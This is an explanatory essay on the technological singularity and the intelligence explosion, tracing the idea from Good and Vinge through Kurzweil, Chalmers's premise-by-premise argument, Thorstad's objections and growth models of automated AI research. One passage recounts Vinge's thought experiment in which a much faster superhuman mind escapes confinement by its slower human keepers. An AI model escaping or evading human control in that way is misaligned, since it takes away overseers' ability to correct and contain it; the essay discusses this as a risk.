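# The Technological Singularity and Human-Machine Integration

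## The singularity: where the idea came from and what the word means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines that can design better machines raise intelligence far beyond the human level, perhaps quickly. In this process, called the intelligence explosion, each generation of systems designs a more capable one. The result would be superintelligence. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) suggested using that word for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

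Such a machine would be dangerous if it had the wrong goals. The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI system pursue goals that the people it affects would endorse. According to the integration claim, people can escape this problem by merging with the machines, because once human and machine thinking work as one system, there is no separate AI left to align. Someone could accept this claim without accepting the claim about an intelligence explosion, or the reverse.

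### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Worry about machines smarter than people is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In a 1951 passage quoted in Wilks's *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), Alan Turing warned that a thinking machine might think better than its makers. He expected people to feel "greatly humbled" as a species even if they could still switch it off.

The word "singularity" has a separate origin. After the mathematician John von Neumann died in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. This progress seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The remark is a single sentence in a long obituary, in Ulam's summary rather than von Neumann's own words, and it does not mention machines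 more intelligent than people.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), a report on an early kind of neural network. He wrote that once people have a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" will then follow. He thought the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. In the same passage he stated the alignment problem, writing that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

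Six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) stated the argument in the form people still quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

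Chalmers quotes the passage but stops just before the condition. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, includes it and answers that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Good wanted the machine soon, and his paper opens with the statement that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine".

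Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, used the word "singularity" for the change that would follow the creation of intelligences greater than our own. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and put it in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints the passage and his later account of it. In *Omni*, he described the transition as "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also complained that nobody could now write a realistic story set more than a century ahead without putting a nuclear war in between. In 2001, he distinguished his idea from von Neumann's. Both men expected a future that nobody could know in advance, but Vinge's reason was that technology would create something smarter than people. His 1993 essay, first a talk at a NASA-sponsored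 symposium, brought the idea to a wider public. It listed AI as only one of several routes to superhuman intelligence and called the alternative of improving humans and their tools "intelligence amplification".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who made the term popular with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), includes merging with AI in his definition of the singularity, rather than treating it as one of several routes there. In a line quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he says that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold by merging with the intelligence we have created", and he calls that event the Singularity. His 2024 sequel is subtitled *When We Merge with AI*. *„Profetul” singularității*, an article from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, summarises his view as the belief that AI will become a part of people instead of replacing them. The same article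 gives his predicted gain by 2045 as a millionfold, a thousand times less than the other figure, so neither number is reliable. His definition matters more than the number, because anyone who adopts it has already accepted that humans will be part of the singularity.

### Three schools and three senses

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered several theses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorted them into three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) and identified a core claim and a strong claim for each.

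Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, holds that technological advances speed up later ones, so people who expect the coming decades to resemble the past ones will underestimate how much will change. The strong version of the claim adds that this change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive.

Vinge's version of the singularity is known as the event horizon. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once something smarter takes over, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known. A stronger form of the claim says that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being at least as smart. For example, to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue.

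That goes too far, because a spectator who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still guess who will win. In an email debate collected as Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney made a similar point with insects. A butterfly knows nothing of human society, yet it keeps away from large animals, including humans, and is often right to. People might likewise predict a few simple things about minds far more intelligent than their own. Vinge, replying in the same debate, claimed only that superhuman intelligence is plausible and that the progress it brings would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. The economist Robin Hanson thought this said little more than that big changes will follow when superhumans arrive.

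The intelligence explosion school includes Good and Yudkowsky himself. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction past its critical point, and the process reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

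Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The horizon school denies that anyone can make that forecast. The explosion school expects progress to outpace the curve, because the designers would then think at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. Evidence for one school may therefore not support another. In a Science Friday radio interview about his 2024 book, Kurzweil said that computing had followed a straight line on a logarithmic graph for 81 years. That is good evidence of steady exponential growth in hardware, but it is no evidence that machines will take over the design work and bend the line upward.

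Chalmers sorts the uses differently, from loose to strict. In the loose sense, a singularity is any increasingly rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. He imagines machines that double their own speed with every two years of work as they experience it. The first doubling takes two years of calendar time, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months. The intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many generations would fit into that time. Chalmers says that physics forbids the infinity. The name does not require one either, since a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity breaks down, whether or not anything becomes infinite there, as Vinge (2005) pointed out in notes for a talk.

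Chalmers's moderate sense falls between the two. It means an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, with or without a runaway increase in speed. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers describes it as a rapid increase to superintelligence "as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent systems in turn". This report uses "singularity" in this moderate sense from here on. The definition leaves the pace fairly open. In his notes, Vinge distinguishes a soft takeoff, in which the transition lasts years and people may argue about when it began, from a hard takeoff of perhaps less than 100 hours.

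Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity," Fortune (2026) reported. Whether he is right depends on which sense of the word he means. He may well be right in the loose sense, which requires only fast and unsettling change. To support the claim in the moderate sense, he would need to show that AI systems are designing their successors and that the gains are leading toward superintelligence.

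### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge named two ways a mind could exceed the human one while asking whether people could keep such a mind confined. One, which he called weak superhumanity, is a mind of the human kind that runs faster. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their house, with little access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that the prisoner would find a way out within some years of the prisoner's own time. Speed alone gives a large advantage, since a week for the masters is about 19,000 years for the prisoner.

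Strong superhumanity means a different kind of mind. Vinge found it hard to say what such a mind would be like, so he offered a comparison. He asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would produce even one human insight in a thousand years of "doggy living." If not, speed cannot replace whatever the dog lacks. He thought that many speculations about superintelligence considered only a faster human mind, and that strong superhumanity was a better guide to what would follow the singularity.

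Chalmers makes the same distinction. He treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a mind that only runs faster is not more intelligent, and weak superhumanity alone would not count as superintelligence. In the 1998 debate, Vinge applied the point to uploading, the transfer of a person from a brain to a computer. If uploads gained only a higher clock rate, they "would not become much greater within themselves", although they would seem superhuman to outsiders.

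The dog example applies less well to people, who, unlike dogs, keep records, build instruments and design other minds. A human-like mind with 19,000 years to spend might design a strongly superhuman mind, in which case weak superhumanity is a stage on the way. In the same debate, Hanson questioned how much speed would help. He argued that progress had quickened over a hundred thousand years while brains ran no faster, and that processors had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might so far have done too little of the world's thinking for the effect to show.

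### The predicted dates

Advocates of the idea have often put years on it. Some of those years have passed.

| Who | Forecast | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, "more probable than not" | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, neither before 2005 nor after 2030 | The early limit held; about four years remain |
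| Yudkowsky, 1996 | A singularity by 2021 | Missed; he had already dropped the estimate by 2010 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity, in his own sense of a merger, in 2045 | Open |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Surprised if human-level AI came within three decades; better than even odds before 2100 | Open |

Good's failed prediction matters less than it seems to, because he claimed only that the event was more likely than not. Yudkowsky based his estimate on hardware trends, but Chalmers had warned that software was the bigger bottleneck.

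Kurzweil has not changed his predicted dates. He told Science Friday that AI would probably pass the Turing test, in which a judge must fail to tell a machine from a person in conversation, before his date of 2029, and said of 2045, "I'm sticking with that prediction". In a podcast interview quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he repeated 2029 for AGI, artificial general intelligence, and thought that people would not yet be convinced in 2026. In 2010 he scored his own forecasts at 86 percent, but *Machines of Loving Grace* mentions much lower independent estimates. Accounts of his 2029 prediction also differ on whether AI will do everything that any human can do or will pass the Turing test. Passing the test is much easier, and a machine could do it while still being far from matching every human ability.

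Sceptics have long joked that such dates keep moving. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always 20 years away. Vinge had met the same complaint in 1993, when a colleague pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. He named his two years so that nobody could accuse him of moving the date. Kurzweil has kept to 2029 for a quarter of a century. The joke therefore doesn't apply to either man, because both predictions could be shown to be wrong by the end of 2030, if people can agree by then on what would count as human-level or superhuman intelligence.

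## The intelligence explosion argument, premise by premise

The case for an intelligence explosion rests on Good's 1965 inference that a machine that surpasses people at everything intellectual would also surpass them at designing machines. Chalmers argues that since people designed the first such machine, if it is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to every later machine, provided that each one does what it is capable of.

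Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers rewrote the argument as a set of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The premises are:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI, before long.
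2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument supports a much slower timetable than most advocates expect. Hanson, who commented on the paper, thought the conclusion too weak to matter because human intelligence is rising anyway. Chalmers replied in 2012 that IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, which would add 90 points in 300 years. That might bring people to the level of AI+, but it would leave them far short of AI++.

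Each premise also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument in New York, complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that this made it empty. If a defeater is anything that might get in the way, the argument amounts to the claim that something will happen unless it doesn't. Chalmers's paper defines a defeater more narrowly, as something that prevents intelligent systems from using an existing ability to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a ban would count. If an AI+ lacked the ability to build anything better than itself, that would not be a defeater, and the third premise would be false. The conclusion therefore has content, although Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a lack of ability.

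He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. People may decide against building AI+, or AI+ systems may conclude that creating successors is not in their interest. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not stop the research, because stopping would raise the chance of a foreign power building such systems first.

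### Equivalence: whether there will be AI

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with the emulation argument. The brain is a machine, meaning that its parts interact according to laws. People will eventually be able to emulate it, that is, to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour. An emulated brain would behave like a human and would therefore be AI.

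Many of the classic arguments against AI are objections to this premise. The philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose held, on different grounds, that no computer could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that AI need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain relies on some unusual quantum process, as Penrose believes, engineers could build a machine that uses it too. John Searle and Ned Block argued that an emulation might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. The one objection he does not fully reject is that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain in ways no machine could copy, though he sees little evidence for it.

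His second argument starts from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence without foresight. People can plan, so they should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced it, because nobody exists on the other planets to notice the failures. Its evolution on Earth is therefore weak evidence about how hard it was to evolve. Intelligence that evolved separately, as in octopuses, is better evidence. Chalmers largely accepted the point and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

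Another commentator, Arkady Plotnitsky, suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate. Chalmers replied that his premise allows centuries for the work. He expects good simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century, and allows a second century for whatever structure remains and a third for the body and its surroundings. He says these are guesses, but an opponent has to claim that three centuries would not be enough.

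Pigliucci's complaint that AI research had little to show after decades of work is no longer a reason to doubt the premise. Chalmers himself wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that today's language models score above the human average on IQ tests. They deny that this amounts to human-level general intelligence, because solving IQ puzzles may go along with wider abilities in people but not in machines. The progress came from machine learning, which Chalmers had listed as one possible route, and did not require emulating a brain. The emulation argument is best read as a proof that AI is possible, whatever route people take.

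### Extension: from AI to AI+

The second premise depends on how people make AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same limitation, since a more accurate emulation of an average brain would still have only average intelligence. It might help indirectly by supplying many fast researchers. Machine learning is extendible because, once a learning algorithm has produced AI, its designers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers also counts sufficiently enhanced human brains as AI+, though he suspects that their biological core would eventually limit them.

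Someone who rejects the premise could say that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be. Chalmers finds this implausible, since it would be odd if evolution had only recently reached the upper limit. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended forever, but the step from AI to AI+ requires only a small extension. Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that a machine of the standard kind can never create one of a more powerful kind. Even if that is right, the standard kind may include minds well beyond Einstein's if it covers everything from mice to Einstein, as Chalmers supposes.

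François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, made a more interesting objection in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In a passage reprinted by Mind Matters (2018), he says that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has, on its own, designed an intelligence greater than itself, and he concludes that a single human brain cannot do it. That may be true, but no single brain has designed an airliner either. People design difficult things in large groups, using inherited tools and knowledge, and the extension premise does not require them to work alone.

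Chollet's observation does expose a gap in Good's inference, however. An AI+ is more intelligent than any one person, but thousands of people may work together to build it. To design something better than itself, it has to outdo the whole group, and being more intelligent than its best member may not be enough. Running many copies of the AI+ could close the gap. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) makes the related point that it matters little whether a system consists of one agent or a hundred if the whole pursues its goals coherently.

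Chollet argues more broadly that intelligence depends on its situation. In the summary reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he describes the brain as one part of a system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. He argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation, and that the environment is what currently limits it. He doubts that a human brain placed in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and adds that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems, and infers that general intelligence does not exist.

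The theorem does not support that inference. It averages over every possible world, and in most of those worlds there are no patterns to learn. A thousand heads in a row would tell you nothing about the next toss. The real world does have patterns, and in such a world some methods are more general than others. MIRI illustrates this with coins. A predictor that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is ideal for one particular coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession is more flexible. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

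(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

This rule can learn the bias of any coin, and after a couple of hundred tosses it does about as well on the 73 percent coin as the specialised predictor. But it cannot detect patterns in the order of the tosses. If the sequence heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads every time, while a person soon sees the pattern and predicts each toss almost perfectly. Generality is therefore a matter of degree. People have more of it than octopuses, which is why people have been able to walk on the Moon.

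Children who grow up in the wild are also weaker evidence than they seem. Human children have nearly always grown up among other people, so evolution did not select for brains that develop properly without them. MIRI's other example is Go. AlphaGo first learned from human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and played far better than any human after three days of teaching itself.

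Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, though, and a program can play millions of games without waiting for anything. A new drug or a new chip factory takes time in the physical world, so the Go example doesn't refute Chollet's claim that the environment is a bottleneck. His description of AI, however, is out of date. In 2017 he could call AI systems extremely specialised, good at Go or at sorting images into known categories, but a single language model can now write programs, translate between languages and solve mathematical problems. Such models acquired this breadth by training on an enormous amount of text written by people. That fits Chollet's view that much of human intelligence is stored in culture, but it also means that a machine can absorb a good deal of what is stored there. Chalmers had given a similar answer to commentators who stressed embodiment and culture, arguing that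 designers can build these in if they are essential. Chollet's objection is therefore a better reason to expect a slow explosion than to think that one is impossible.

### Amplification and the proportionality thesis

For the third premise, Chalmers recasts Good's reasoning as a mathematical induction. Let AI<sub>1</sub> be the first AI+, let AI<sub>0</sub> be its human or artificial creator, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If each AI<sub>n</sub> in the series creates an AI<sub>n+1</sub> that exceeds its intelligence by at least δ, and enough steps of size δ add up to superintelligence, then there will be superintelligence.

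Nearly everything in this argument is true by definition or by mathematics. The exception is the assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The third premise follows easily if this thesis is true. If it fails early on, the series of increasingly intelligent systems may stop just above the human level.

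Chalmers gives an example of how it might fail. A 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. These gains add up to 20 percent, but because each applies to an already improved system, the true total is about 21 percent. The table compares this series with one in which the gain stays at 10 percent, with both starting from an intelligence of 1.

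| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.155 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.184 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.206 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.213 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.214 |

The systems in the right-hand column keep improving forever but never get more than about 21 percent above the starting level. Those in the left-hand column pass 100 times the starting level at the 49th generation. Chalmers suggests a hundredfold gain as a stand-in for superintelligence. At one generation a year, reaching that level would take about half a century, which still fits his definition of "soon after".

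McDermott raised the same problem in general terms, arguing that a series of ever smaller increases will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that the definitions rule out such a series, since every step must be at least δ. That is correct, but McDermott can still say that from some point on, no system will be able to create a successor that meets the definition. Chalmers agreed that this was the real issue. He wrote that the prospects for a singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it.

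Chalmers only needs the thesis to hold for one kind of system that people can build, over perhaps 100 generations. He also has a fallback in case intelligence itself stops growing. A system that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years would have effects close to those of superintelligence, even if no individual part of it were much more intelligent than a person. By his definitions, this would be an explosion of speed and numbers, since he does not count extra speed as extra intelligence.

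Another problem is that a 10 percent gain depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If successive systems score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a test, each score is ten times the last. On a logarithmic scale, the same systems score 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the gains are 100, 50 and 33 percent, and returns seem to diminish even though the machines are the same. Chalmers says that the argument should use a scale that matches what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, but there is no agreed scale of that kind.

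### The argument without "intelligence"

Pigliucci's central complaint was that nobody can tell AI from AI+, or AI+ from AI++, without a definition of intelligence and a way to measure it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop a stronger version of this argument. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and they argue that there is no neutral way to decide how much each should count. Any formula that gives a system a single score will therefore have an about equally plausible rival that gives a very different score. They point out that people who describe intelligence as growing exponentially assume it can be measured as a single quantity.

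Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) answers an objection of this sort by arguing that intelligence has to exist only in the fuzzy way that all concepts do. A fuzzy concept is enough to support the claim that people are more intelligent than mice, but not the proportionality thesis, which requires each generation to gain as much as the one before.

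Chalmers had anticipated the difficulty and restated the argument using two abilities in place of intelligence. The first, G, is self-amplifying, which means that systems with more of it are also better at creating systems that have it. The second, H, depends on G and is something people care about.

More exactly, let G′ be the highest G of any system that a given system could create. G is self-amplifying if people can create something with more G than they have and if, in the systems that follow, multiplying G by some factor multiplies G′ by at least the same factor. Suppose people have a G of 1 and can build a system with a G of 1.1. That system can then build one with a G of at least 1.21, which can build one with at least 1.33, and so on. The link between G and H can be loose, as long as a large enough increase in G will produce any given level of H. If a hundredfold increase in H requires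 a thousandfold increase in G, it will take 73 generations at 10 percent each, compared with 49 if H rises in proportion to G.

The restated argument is valid, but it has no content until someone says what G is. Pigliucci reasonably objected that Chalmers's talk left G unspecified. The paper suggests programming ability. People may be able to create systems that program better than they do, and those systems may be able to create even better programmers. This claim is easier to test than one about intelligence in general, because researchers can measure how well a system programs. But the argument still assumes that each gain in programming ability leads to another gain of the same proportion.

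It is also unclear which abilities would rise along with G. Chalmers's list of things people care about includes doing science, waging war, making peace, taking over the world and being happy. He thinks science is a more plausible candidate than happiness. A better designer of machines need not be happier, although it might be better at creating happy machines. Wisdom may be less closely tied to G than calculation is. An explosion in G could therefore be dangerous, because the ability to build powerful machines might grow much faster than the ability to choose good aims for them.

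Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be uneven in this way. They describe it as "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas and worse than people in others, with occasional errors that few humans would make. Abilities that tend to go together in people may not go together in machines. This does not refute Chalmers's restated argument, which needs only one self-amplifying ability. But if designing better AI requires many abilities, the weakest could hold back the rest.

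### Whether the gains would last

Chalmers offers little direct evidence for the proportionality thesis. He observes that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can lead to a large difference in what they design. Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds two faults with this example. First, it comes from a single moment at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it cannot show that the gains would continue over many generations. Second, intelligence is not the same as the ability to design machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have done his work. Restricting the claim to design ability does not help,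 because Turing's machines could not design anything. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the thesis with little historical support.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley suggested a parody that shows the same weakness. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and an explosion of teaching would follow, but nobody expects one. Chalmers, who reports the parody in his reply, says that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the human brain limits how far the process can go. AI may not share those limits, but the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot establish the conclusion.

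Thorstad thinks there are positive reasons to expect the gains to shrink. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. The slowest part of a process can also limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process will never run more than ten times faster. Physical limits apply as well. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

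Thorstad treats these as reasons for doubt, not as proof that an explosion is impossible. He argues that because the hypothesis is extraordinary, its supporters need extraordinary evidence. The version he criticizes predicts a rapid and accelerating rise in intelligence by several orders of magnitude. Chalmers's argument allows decades and requires only that the gains do not fade too soon. The objection from shrinking gains applies to both versions, but the demand for extraordinary evidence is stronger for the fast one.

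One of Thorstad's arguments now looks weaker than when he published it. He cited studies of chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks in which exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance, and he invited his opponents to name a measure that grew exponentially. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has since provided one. It measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. This is evidence against the claim that gains are linear at best, but it does not establish the proportionality thesis, because task length is not the same as intelligence and companies spent much more on computing over the same period.

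Similar caution applies to the argument that nobody has ever seen an intelligence explosion begin. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi wrote that no system had shown sustained self-improvement and that every experiment had levelled off after one or two rounds. He added that spending on AI research was rising steeply while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The MMLU comparison is weak evidence, because scores cannot exceed 100 percent and gains have to shrink as models get close to that. The claim about self-improvement is also less secure than it was. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision and according to ratings by its own models. That is AI helping to build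 AI, but the figure does not show whether each round of improvement makes the next one larger.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats self-improvement as an investment and asks how much further improvement each gain produces when a system uses its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that resulted from each neutron. When k was 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the operators shut the reactor down. It rose that slowly because a small share of the neutrons appeared after a delay. Without the delay, the same k would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. The speed of an explosion therefore depends on both the return from each round and the time each round takes.

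Chalmers's shrinking series corresponds to a k of one half, since each gain leads to a further gain half as large. Yudkowsky calls any outcome with k below one an "intelligence fizzle". If k is slightly above one, AI speeds up economic growth gradually and people have some time to react. If k is well above one and the rounds are short, a single system could improve very quickly by rewriting its software or getting more computers.

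He leans towards the last possibility. He argues that human evolution did not need ever longer periods to produce substantial gains in thinking ability, although he calls his short version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified". He also points out that people invented agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use what it learned to improve the hardware and software it thinks with. Unlike a pile of uranium, an intelligent system can also look for a way round whatever is slowing it down.

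Thorstad answers that good ideas get harder to find, whoever is looking for them. But his own example of the computer chip shows that progress can continue anyway. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling because companies put far more people and money into the work. In an intelligence explosion, AI would supply the extra researchers, and each improvement could make them more numerous or more capable. Falling productivity would stop the process only if ideas became harder to find faster than research effort grew.

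## When self-improvement speeds up without limit, and when it fades

Economists write the race between research effort and the growing difficulty of finding ideas as an equation. Let A be the capability of AI and dA/dt the rate at which it rises. Then

dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>

where k sets the starting pace and r is the return on capability. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement. With a larger r it more than doubles the rate, and with a smaller r it less than doubles it. The table starts from A = 1, with k at 1 per year.

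| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | no finite value |
| 3 | 6.25 | 20.1 | |

In the left-hand column, A rises forever, but its growth rate falls from 100 percent a year at the start to 50 percent after two years and keeps falling. The middle column shows ordinary exponential growth. In the right-hand column, A passes every finite number before the second year ends, so its graph has a vertical asymptote at two years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls this singular growth.

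Any r above 1 leads to an asymptote in this equation. Starting from A = 1, it takes 1/(k(r − 1)) years to reach, so with k = 1 it takes two years for an r of 1.5 and ten years for an r of 1.1. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that a system that improves at least this fast must reach the asymptote by that date.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Supporters of these models claim only that the curve could fit for a time, perhaps as capability rises by many orders of magnitude, before some other factor changes the trend.

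### Where the exponent comes from

Recent work usually derives r from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ is 0.5, because researchers repeat one another's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find. When β is above zero, a team of fixed size achieves a smaller percentage gain each year. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to growth in the number of people working on it.

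AI changes the model by making the workforce depend on the technology. Suppose AI can do research as well as people can, and let A now measure its efficiency, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power, or compute. If C is the compute available for research, the AI workforce is

L = CA

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup> = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

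If compute stays fixed, δC<sup>λ</sup> is a constant, and the equation has the same form as the first one, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore explosive only if λ is greater than β. Doubling the efficiency of AI doubles the workforce, which multiplies its output by 2<sup>λ</sup>. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2<sup>β</sup>. This condition serves the same purpose as the proportionality thesis in Chalmers's argument.

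Ord points out that this is really a model of an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards it as a lower bound, since the same researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. The bound holds only if AI can already replace human researchers completely, as the derivation assumes.

### Estimates of λ and β

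In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated the ratio λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. (Many papers also call this ratio r, but it is not the exponent r in the equation above.) For computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, Ho and Whitfill compared the number of published papers, a stand-in for research effort, with how quickly each field's software had become more efficient.

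*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, puts the central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues calculated what the central estimates would mean if AI took over all AI research and nothing else held it back. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is 1.39, and each doubling of efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for software alone, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. If the series continued, infinitely many more doublings would fit into the next two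 months, so the model must fail before then.

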